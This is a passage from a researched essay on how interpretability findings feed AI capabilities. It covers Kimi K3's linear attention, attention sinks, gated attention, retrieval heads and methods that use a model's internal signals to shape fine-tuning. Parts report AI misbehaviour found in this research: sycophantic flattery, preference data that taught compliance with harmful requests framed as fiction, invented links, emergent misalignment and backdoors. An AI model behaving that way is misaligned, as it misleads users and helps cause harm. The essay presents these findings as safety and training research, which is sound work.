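None of the production models described here uses H3 or Hyena layers, but some very large models use related designs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention, and the other 24 use full attention. Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November, keeps the 69 KDA layers and restricts each of the other 24 to at most 2,048 selected positions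 at a time. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA. IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with layers from Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. The largest H3 hybrid had roughly a thousandth as many weights. Moonshot had tested the design a year earlier in a 48-billion-weight model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that the design outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on both short and long texts.

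Linear attention stores associations in a table of numbers S. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and adds their product to S. To look something up, it multiplies S by a query q:

new S = old S + v kᵀ, output = S q

If the same key comes up twice, first with the value 2 and then with 5, the table returns their sum, 7. The delta rule, from which KDA takes its name, first reads what S already holds under the key and then corrects it:

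new S = old S − β (old S k − v) kᵀ

With a key of length 1 and β = 1, the second entry replaces the first and the table returns 5. KDA adds gates that let different parts of the memory fade at different speeds.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces KDA's ancestry through linear attention, an architecture called DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet, and does not mention induction heads. It traces the gates to an older recurrent network, the LSTM. But KDA also has a documented link to Mamba, since the 2024 paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet is subtitled *Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule*. KDA also passes its queries, keys and values through short convolutions, which capture links between neighbouring tokens much as H3's shift SSM did. Short convolutions are far older than H3, so this resemblance is weak evidence of descent.

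Other developers have used different methods to reduce the computation attention requires. SemiAnalysis lists GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4, MiniMax M3 and MiMo V3 as using forms of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their leading models to show whether these contain linear-attention or SSM layers.

It is also unclear how much KDA adds to what K3 can do. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous model's. Moonshot credited the gain to several changes together, including better data and a different way of connecting layers.

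### How much credit induction heads deserve

In 2023, a forum post titled *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real-world example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It cited H3's use of the work on induction heads and a statement in the Hyena paper that the work "would not have been possible without" research on how transformers work, among other things. The post expressed doubt that the two papers would speed up AI much or that architectures of this type would become the state of the art, but it treated the papers as evidence that a better understanding of AI systems leads to more capable ones.

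One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as the commenter knew, it had produced no real gains in capability, and none that lasted as models grew. This fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs informed by human insight. But the commenter added that because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

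The reply has held up for H3 and Hyena, but not for the broader family of architectures. Kimi K3 shows that layers with a fixed-size memory can work in a leading open-weight model, which the original post's author had thought unlikely. K3 still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, so the design that lasted is a hybrid of the two layer types. Whether K3 also counts against the claim about interpretability depends on how its designers drew on research into induction heads.

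Induction heads are a well-documented inspiration for the early designs. The papers on H3, Hyena and Mamba all name induction heads or the research on them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts goes further, writing that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models", naming Based and H3. He also credits the study of attention sinks, a different quirk of transformers, with fundamental improvements. Potts was defending the field against the charge that it had produced nothing useful, so he counts contributions to capabilities in its favour. In the debate over safety, such contributions count against the field, and both sides have reasons to overstate them.

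The finding also gave designers a test. With it, Fu and colleagues needed only two-layer models and 5,000 training examples to expose a weakness that would otherwise have taken expensive training runs to find. But H3 and Hyena passed the first versions of the test and still recalled poorly on real text. Arora and colleagues discovered this by sorting the models' prediction errors, without looking at the models' internals. The improved test helps explain why a model like K3 would keep some full attention, although Fu and colleagues had already found by experiment that adding two attention layers helps.

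The claim that induction heads were a necessary cause is much harder to defend. Research on associative recall goes back to at least 1969, and Fu and colleagues took their version of the task from a 2016 paper that predates transformers. Gates came from recurrent networks, and linear attention dates from 2020. Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, so every developer had a reason to look for something more efficient. Without the discovery of induction heads, designers would probably have arrived at similar layers somewhat later, because the failures that *Zoology* found were visible in the models' ordinary predictions.

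## Attention sinks and cheaper long-context inference

Engineers can also process long texts with fewer computing resources while keeping ordinary attention. Several methods grew out of the observation that many attention heads in trained transformers give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks and explained why they arise. Some large open-weight models now have parts designed to serve the same function as these sinks. Researchers disagree about whether such work counts as interpretability, which affects how many capability gains can be attributed to the field.

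### Why attention has to go somewhere

Like linear attention, ordinary attention uses queries, keys and values. A head compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, which gives each of those tokens a score a. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + … + e^(a_n))

An attention head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Because softmax divides every term by the total, the weights always add up to one. But a head often has nothing useful to contribute. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy if the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Its weights must still add up to one, and spreading them over irrelevant tokens would add noise to the residual stream.

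Training finds a way around this. The first token acquires a key that scores highly with almost any query, and a value close to zero, so attention paid to it adds almost nothing to the output. In this example with four tokens, the current token has no use for any of the others:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e^score | 54.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
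| Weight | 94.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Value | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight if token 1 is missing | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With all four tokens, the output is 0.017 × (6 + 3 + 3), or about 0.2, so the head contributes almost nothing. Without the first token, the same scores and values produce an output of 4, about 19 times as large, because softmax redistributes the first token's attention among the other three.

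Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token usually becomes the attention sink because every later token can attend to it. To test whether its meaning mattered, they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, and the model attended to the line breaks instead.

Attention sinks occur alongside massive activations, a few entries in a token's activation that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) links these activations to the concentration of attention. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra key and value built into each head, most of the attention went to that extra pair. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that an extra key was enough to draw the sink away from the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) looked for the exact cause in the smallest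 GPT-2 and reports that removing a single learned term from the queries greatly weakens the sink.

### Keeping the first tokens in memory

While a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but models break down when the first token leaves the cache. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With a cache of the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. When line breaks replaced the original first four tokens, it was 5.60.

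The method, StreamingLLM, keeps those four tokens and requires no further training. With it, several models ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens. Not every model depended on its sinks as heavily as Llama-2 did. Falcon-7B's perplexity, for example, only improved from 17.9 to 12.1.

StreamingLLM generated tokens up to 22.2 times as fast as the alternative that Xiao and colleagues tested, which recomputes the whole window of recent tokens for each new one. That alternative is slow, so the figure does not measure how much faster chatbots became. StreamingLLM also does not extend a model's memory, because the model cannot use anything in the middle of the text once the cache has dropped it. This is acceptable for a long casual chat but not for questions about a contract.

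Xiao and colleagues list NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers among the software packages that adopted StreamingLLM. The underlying problem remains. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the same collapse when the first tokens leave the window and applies the same remedy.

### Register tokens in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why a method for locating objects worked badly on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, after working well on its predecessor. They found that about 2% of the patches had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest. These were mostly patches of plain background, such as sky, that resembled their neighbours.

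Probes helped explain what the model used these patches for. A linear probe identified the position of a normal patch 42% of the time, but that of an outlier only 23% of the time. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image. Probes trained to tell types of aircraft apart were right 79% of the time when given a single outlier patch and 17% when given a normal one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was overwriting uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

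They therefore trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and that the software discards at the end. The outliers disappeared. With four registers, DINOv2's score for locating objects in a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. Its accuracy at classifying images barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.8%, and another model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse at locating objects. Registers improve quality but do not save computation, because they lengthen the input a little.

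Meta released versions of DINOv2 with registers, which *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares with the originals. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a newer design that includes four registers by default. The original explanation of registers may need revising. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that adding a single register to an already trained model reproduces much of the effect of four trained ones, and suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations.

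### Built-in sinks and gates

Later language models have a substitute for the sink built into every attention head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models in which each head learns a number s that goes into the denominator of softmax:

weight of token j = e^(a_j) / (e^s + e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_n))

The weights no longer have to add up to one. If s = 4 and all four tokens in the example score 0, each gets 1.7%, and the remaining 93% is not assigned to any token. This is useful in gpt-oss because every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, so in a long text it cannot attend to the first token. OpenAI cites StreamingLLM and an earlier proposal to add 1 to the denominator, but it does not report how much the term helps.

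Xiaomi measured the effect in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which presents a model with 309 billion weights that uses the same sink term. In 39 of the model's 48 layers, attention reaches back only 128 tokens, which by Xiaomi's count makes the KV cache nearly six times smaller for long texts. In a smaller test model, this kind of layout lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.3 to 54.9, and adding the sink term raised it to 58.3. With the term, the test model also matched full attention on a recall test with 32,000 tokens. The savings come from the short windows, which the sink term makes usable without losing quality. The later model described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) keeps the 128-token window.

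The built-in term does not fully replace the natural sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found attention concentrated on the first token in the middle layers of gpt-oss. The paper suggests this is because the term has no value attached to it, so heads that use the first token to add a constant to their output still need that token.

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba changed a different part of the head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output by a gate that the model computes from the current token x:

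new output = σ(W x) ⊙ old output

Here W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to add can spread its attention evenly and set its gate close to 0. In the four-token example, equal weights would give an output of 3, and a gate of 0.07 would reduce it to about 0.2, roughly the same as with the sink.

In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average size of the largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, while running time rose by less than 2%. Training also became more stable. At one high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated one did well. Qiu and colleagues think smaller activations may explain the added stability, because they cause fewer rounding errors.

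The largest gain came from extending a smaller model's context beyond the lengths in its training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, while the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.8 and 79.5). Both had trained on that length, so attention sinks seem to do little harm at familiar lengths.

Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, and other developers have adopted the method. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion weights and one gate per attention head. In a trial, a model with 100 billion weights averaged 64.4 on six benchmarks with gates and 62.5 with a learned sink. StepFun regards the gate as a sink that adjusts to the text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search with gates in 27 of its 32 layers.

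### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

Only a few attention heads need to see a whole text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by inserting a sentence (the "needle") into a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. As the model wrote its answer, they recorded which earlier token each head attended to most. If that token was in the needle and matched the token the model was writing, they counted it as copied:

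retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues called every head that scored at least 0.1 on average a retrieval head. These made up about 3% to 6% of the heads in all the models they studied, and chat models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

Ablation confirmed that these heads matter. In one test, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluent English but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Ablating the highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model below 50 on the test, while ablating random other heads had much less effect. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, which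 suggests that they had found nothing to copy.

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang et al., 2024) used this division of labour to shrink the KV cache. At a million tokens, the cache of Llama-3-8B takes up at least 137 gigabytes, more than a single high-end AI chip of the time could hold. DuoAttention keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. The other heads store only the first few tokens, as in StreamingLLM, and a few hundred recent ones.

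To sort the heads, the method gives each one a number α between 0 and 1 and mixes two kinds of attention:

output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to first and recent tokens)

Training adjusts only the αs and leaves the model's weights fixed. It pushes the mixed model to match the original while recalling ten passkeys hidden in a long text, and it penalises high values of α. Heads whose α stays high need the full text. Sorting the heads takes a few hours on eight chips, and afterwards each head uses only one of the two kinds of attention.

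Xiao and colleagues kept the full cache for 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. These shares are far above 5% partly because they used a different test, which measures how much the output changes when a head loses access to the middle of the text. The output can change a lot even if the head doesn't copy anything. In Llama-3, each group of heads also shares one cache, so the method has to sort whole groups.

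| Largest gain | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory while writing | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Speed of writing | 2.18 times | 1.50 times |
| Speed of reading the prompt | 1.73 times | 1.63 times |

DuoAttention lost little accuracy. When Llama-3-70B kept half of its cache, its MMLU score went from 79.38% to 79.35% and its score on a programming test from 47.9% to 47.1%. StreamingLLM, with the same amount of memory, scored 5.6% on the programming test. However, *CateKV* (2026) reports that DuoAttention's accuracy drops noticeably when less than 30% of the heads keep the full cache. CateKV reduces the drop by giving different treatment to those remaining heads whose attention stays similar from one query to the next.

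Other successors simplify the sorting or apply it in new ways. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) classifies heads from the model's weights, without running any text through it. *RedKnot* (2026), a system for running models, reuses a document's stored keys and values when the document appears again in a different prompt. It recomputes mainly the heads that depend on distant text, which made up 3.2% to 16.6% of the cached heads in three models.

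Retrieval heads can also be used to create training data. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, ablated them in a copy of a model and trained the original to prefer its own answers to the copy's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average benchmark score at a length of 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Ablating random heads instead gave 47.0, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right heads. The result was weaker for Qwen3-8B, where ablating random heads worked slightly better at that length.

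### Whether this is interpretability

Finding out why perplexity jumps from 5 to 5,000 looks like ordinary debugging rather than interpretability research. Engineers would have investigated such a failure even if the term "interpretability" had never existed, and most of the teams above set out to make models faster or better. Potts anticipates this objection and accepts that much of the analysis of sinks and outliers was ad hoc and relied on intuition, but he insists that "it is still interpretability work". He thinks that excluding the step from analysis to improvement defines the field too narrowly.

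Potts is right about most of these cases, in which researchers looked inside a model to explain what it did. The StreamingLLM researchers looked at attention patterns, formed a hypothesis and tested it with line breaks. Darcet and colleagues used probes, and Wu and colleagues present retrieval heads as a contribution to mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability research has also borrowed from efficiency work, as when *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used DuoAttention's sorting procedure to study how models work. Gated attention is the weakest case for Potts's view, since Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants by performance and studied the sinks to explain why the best one worked.

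Few of these advances count as capabilities externalities, though, because most did not draw on safety research.

| Advance | Did study of internals lead to it? | Did it draw on safety-motivated research? |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Yes | No |
| Register tokens | Yes | No |
| Sink term in gpt-oss | Partly, through StreamingLLM | No |
| Gated attention | Mostly no | No |
| DuoAttention | Yes | Indirectly, through induction heads |

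On the broad definition, interpretability contributed to at least four advances. Only DuoAttention and Ma and Okazaki's training method have a traceable link to safety research, and that link is indirect. Both are connected to it through Wu and colleagues, who took inspiration from induction heads when they looked for retrieval heads. Even in DuoAttention's case, the final step toward cheaper inference was deliberate. Wu and colleagues' paper recommended taking retrieval heads into account when compressing the KV cache, and two of its five authors then worked on DuoAttention, which appeared six months later.

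Someone who worries about the pace of AI may not care why an advance was made, and the longer list is evidence that understanding a model's internals helps people improve it. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers could have slowed AI progress by withholding their findings. Most of this work came from universities and companies that wanted better models, and several of the remedies had precedents outside interpretability. Darcet and colleagues trace the idea of extra tokens to a 2020 translation model. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that had already used gates to remove extreme activations, so that engineers could store models with less precise numbers.

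Safety researchers have since used these findings too. *Surgery* (2026) uses attention sinks to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning, and *Heads of Security* (2026) adds gates to attention, including the sink term in gpt-oss, to make models more resistant to instructions hidden in the text they process. But *Surgery* also mentions work in which sinks strengthened backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model.

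## Using internal signals to shape training

Developers can also use a model's internals to influence what it learns. After training a language model to predict general text, they usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or masters a task. The model often learns more from these examples than developers intended. For example, if raters preferred flattering answers, a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter. Developers usually discover such side effects by testing the finished model, and then have to adjust the data and train again. They can use internal signals to find some of these effects before fine-tuning starts and to prevent others while it runs.

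### Screening data with persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2025 project with Anthropic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can compute the vector from just a written description of the trait, again by subtracting one average activation from another.

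To predict whether a training example would strengthen the trait, the researchers compare the response in the dataset with the one the model would have written anyway. They run both through the model, save the activations at one layer, and measure how far the difference extends along the persona vector v:

predicted shift = (h_dataset − h_own) · v / ‖v‖

The subtraction matters because a model learns little from a flattering response if it would have flattered the user just as much. The higher this measure was, the more the trait grew after fine-tuning, according to *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*. A developer can therefore use it to flag a whole dataset or single examples before training.

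Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) extends the method to preference data, pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one is chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The open-weight model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

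The researchers collected 150 prompts of this kind and averaged the difference in activations between the complying and refusing responses. They then computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average. The highest-ranked pairs had harmful prompts, with a chosen response that complied and a rejected one that refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics.

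At this scale, the probe did better than two other methods of ranking the same data: a language model that compared the toxicity of the two responses, and a method based on how each pair would change the model's weights. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the weight-based method and $500 with the language model, not counting the cost of building the probe.

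### Predictive data debugging

Researchers can compute such vectors only for behaviour they already suspect. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for finding problems that nobody has thought of, which it calls predictive data debugging. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the open Olmo models. The procedure relies on a sparse autoencoder:

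1. Run both responses of every pair through the model and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. Each group stands for a concept, such as refusal or religious texts.
3. Group pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response is the chosen one.
4. For each group of pairs and each concept, measure whether the concept leans towards the chosen responses more than it does in the rest of the dataset.

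For a single pair, the lean is

u = (features active only in the chosen response − features active only in the rejected one) / (features in the concept)

and the score for a group of pairs is

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

Suppose the refusal concept has ten features. In a typical pair about crimes in fiction, one feature is active only in the chosen response and six only in the rejected one, so u = −0.5. If the average u in the rest of the dataset is 0.1, then Δ = −0.6, and training on these pairs should make the model less likely to refuse on such topics. Subtracting that average corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected responses, since chosen responses may activate more features simply because they are longer.

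A second version of the procedure starts by selecting the prompts that most strongly express some concept, such as physics, and then looks for changes in the responses that are specific to those prompts.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the training and compared the model's responses before and after. The first version's predictions fitted the measured changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the second version, R² was 0.58, perhaps because many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data and barely affect the model. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder measured both the predictions and the outcomes, so the fit may be worse elsewhere. Standard safety tests, however, confirmed one important prediction, that DPO on Dolci would make the model comply with more harmful requests.

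The examples responsible were often requests that used a story as a pretext. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, in which an AI character has to find a drug dealer. The chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Other groups of pairs taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, or to offer links, almost always invented, on sensitive topics. One group consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a subject a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for.

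These findings were possible because Ai2, which develops Olmo, publishes its data and intermediate models. Ai2 quotes Goodfire's researchers as saying that they could change one component and measure the effect against the official versions. Outsiders can't do this with most leading models, although the companies that develop them could.

Knowing about a problem makes it possible to remove the examples, but Bhalla and colleagues got better results from reward shaping. It subtracts a concept's score s from the reward r that training tries to increase:

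r′ = r − λs

If a flattering response has a reward of 2 and a flattery score of 1.5, and a plain one has a reward of 1.2 and a flattery score of 0.1, then subtracting the flattery scores with λ = 1 gives new rewards of 0.5 and 1.1, so training favours the plain response. In tests on four models with up to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models kept much of the accuracy gain from DPO.

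Behaviour limited to particular kinds of prompt was harder to correct. For four such behaviours, including the physics flattery and the invented links, the best available intervention lowered the average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Filtering out questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it after DPO. The researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

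### Steering and ablation during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep a dataset despite its side effects. Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors, adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the data requires an activation of 3 along the sycophancy direction, and the model produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so fitting the data no longer requires that change to the weights. The model then still produces 1 when the developer removes the added 2.

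Developers can also steer against the trait after training, but The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that this makes the model less intelligent. Chen and Arditi compared this method with preventative steering in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, since learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%. Both steering methods returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy was 37% with steering after training and 79% with preventative steering. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

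A stable MMLU score does not rule out other changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data designed to instil sycophancy or hallucination. On the hallucination data, the strongest preventative steering reduced one model's compliance with harmful requests from 72% to 4%, although the steering was not aimed at refusals. Another model's compliance rose slightly, from 8% to 12%, when the researchers steered for sycophancy. Sycophancy and hallucination still appeared in 28% to 95% of responses with steering, compared with 89% to 100% without it. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain part of the difference in results. Each result comes from a single training run.

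Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction associated with an unwanted trait from the model's activations during training. Weight changes that would strengthen the trait along this direction can't improve the model's predictions, because the later layers never receive that part of the activations. After training, the developer turns the ablation off.

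Researchers have used concept ablation against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the method reduced this effect roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that the choice of directions matters. Ablating a small set of directions linked to misalignment prevented broad misalignment from forming, but the misalignment rate stayed at 27.5% when the researchers ablated the same number of random directions.

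*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by discouraging a model from strengthening a chosen set of features during fine-tuning. The misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

Inoculation prompting is an alternative to these methods that requires no access to internals. It tells the model during training to show the unwanted trait, so that the model treats the trait as a response to the instruction and not as part of its general character. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared the methods in nine experiments where a model had to learn one trait from the data but not another. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered good compromises on average, and concept ablation did worse.

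Steering had an advantage when a prompt could not bring out the trait, for example when the model refused to write hate speech even when told to. Steering worked in two of three such experiments, whereas prompting was among the weakest methods. Prompting also left more traces, since instructions resembling the original prompt could bring the trait back. The researchers' own method, which temporarily attaches extra weights trained to make the model misbehave, did somewhat better than both, but the uncertainty was large. The case for using the model's internals is therefore weak when a prompt can easily produce the trait.

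### Arithmetic in pirate speech

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath proposes making such choices continuously, for every training example. He calls this intentional design, and illustrates it with a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, which is all the developer wants, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

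Training works by computing a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each number in the model would affect the loss. Usually developers need the gradient for the weights, but the same calculation provides one for the activations. Let g be the gradient at one token with its sign reversed, so that it points in the direction that lowers the loss. Goodfire splits it up with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For a feature with direction d and strength z,

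score = average over all tokens of z × (d · g)

The inner product d · g measures how much the example pushes the activation along the feature. Multiplying by z makes a feature count only at tokens where it is active. In a toy version where each activation has two numbers, the arithmetic feature has the direction (1, 0) and the pirate feature (0, 1). The table gives made-up values for three tokens of "7 plus 5 be 12, matey".

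| | "be" | "12" | "matey" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.8) | |
| Strength of the arithmetic feature | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Strength × inner product | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Strength of the pirate feature | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Strength × inner product | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.77 |

Training on this text would strengthen both features, with a slightly larger effect on pirate speech. In Goodfire's real example, training also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with either lesson. Because each feature has a plain-language label, a person or another model could read the list and decide what to keep.

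Deleting the pirate component of g would not stop the model from learning pirate speech. At "matey", the deletion would turn g from (0, 0.8) into (0, 0), so the token would no longer contribute to training at this layer. But the training text is still full of pirate words, and the model still gets a lower loss by predicting them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Goodfire's Dan Balsam, McGrath explains that components supporting pirate speech exist throughout the model. If the developer blocks the gradient halfway through the model, training uses a later component instead.

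*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides independent evidence for this. Removing the misaligned directions from the activations prevented misalignment, but removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect.

In the interview, McGrath recommends methods that change what the model tends to learn instead of blocking it, such as inoculation prompting. Balsam adds preventative steering. In the essay's example of arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the accent if something else already accounts for it. According to the essay, algorithms exist for choosing among the components of a gradient, but the pirate example only lists the features and does not include a model that learned the arithmetic without the accent. McGrath also concedes that a developer could solve this particular problem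 in other ways, such as training on pairs of solutions with and without pirate speech. The hope is that intentional design would need no extra data.

### Rewards from a probe

Goodfire's most fully developed example uses probes to reduce hallucinations. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Checking a biography takes an expert, or a language model with web search, and training requires far too many checks for either to be affordable. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, therefore trained probes to imitate the fact-checker. They worked with Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B-IT:

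1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the claims and checked them with web search.
2. The researchers used the results to train one probe that finds claims in a text and another that estimates whether a claim is a hallucination.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
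4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, whose weights never change, so that the model in training can't raise its score merely by altering its own activations.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely. To discourage unreadable or irrelevant text, the reward also includes ratings from the original Gemma.

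The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model produced, the trained model avoided 10. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing, which prevented follow-on errors and seems to have made the model more careful. The model resolved 13 more by correcting or retracting them. Someone who downloaded the trained model and ran it without the probes would get only the initial reduction of 10.

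Much of the gain did not require reinforcement learning. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma cut hallucinations by about 30%. The full result also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to pick one. When Gemma instead graded the candidates in writing, on a scale from 1 to 10, the success rate with 256 candidates was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. The system still missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations and failed to resolve 42% of those it caught.

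Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps of training. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels that the probes needed at the start. *Features as Rewards*, a summary on Goodfire's website, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

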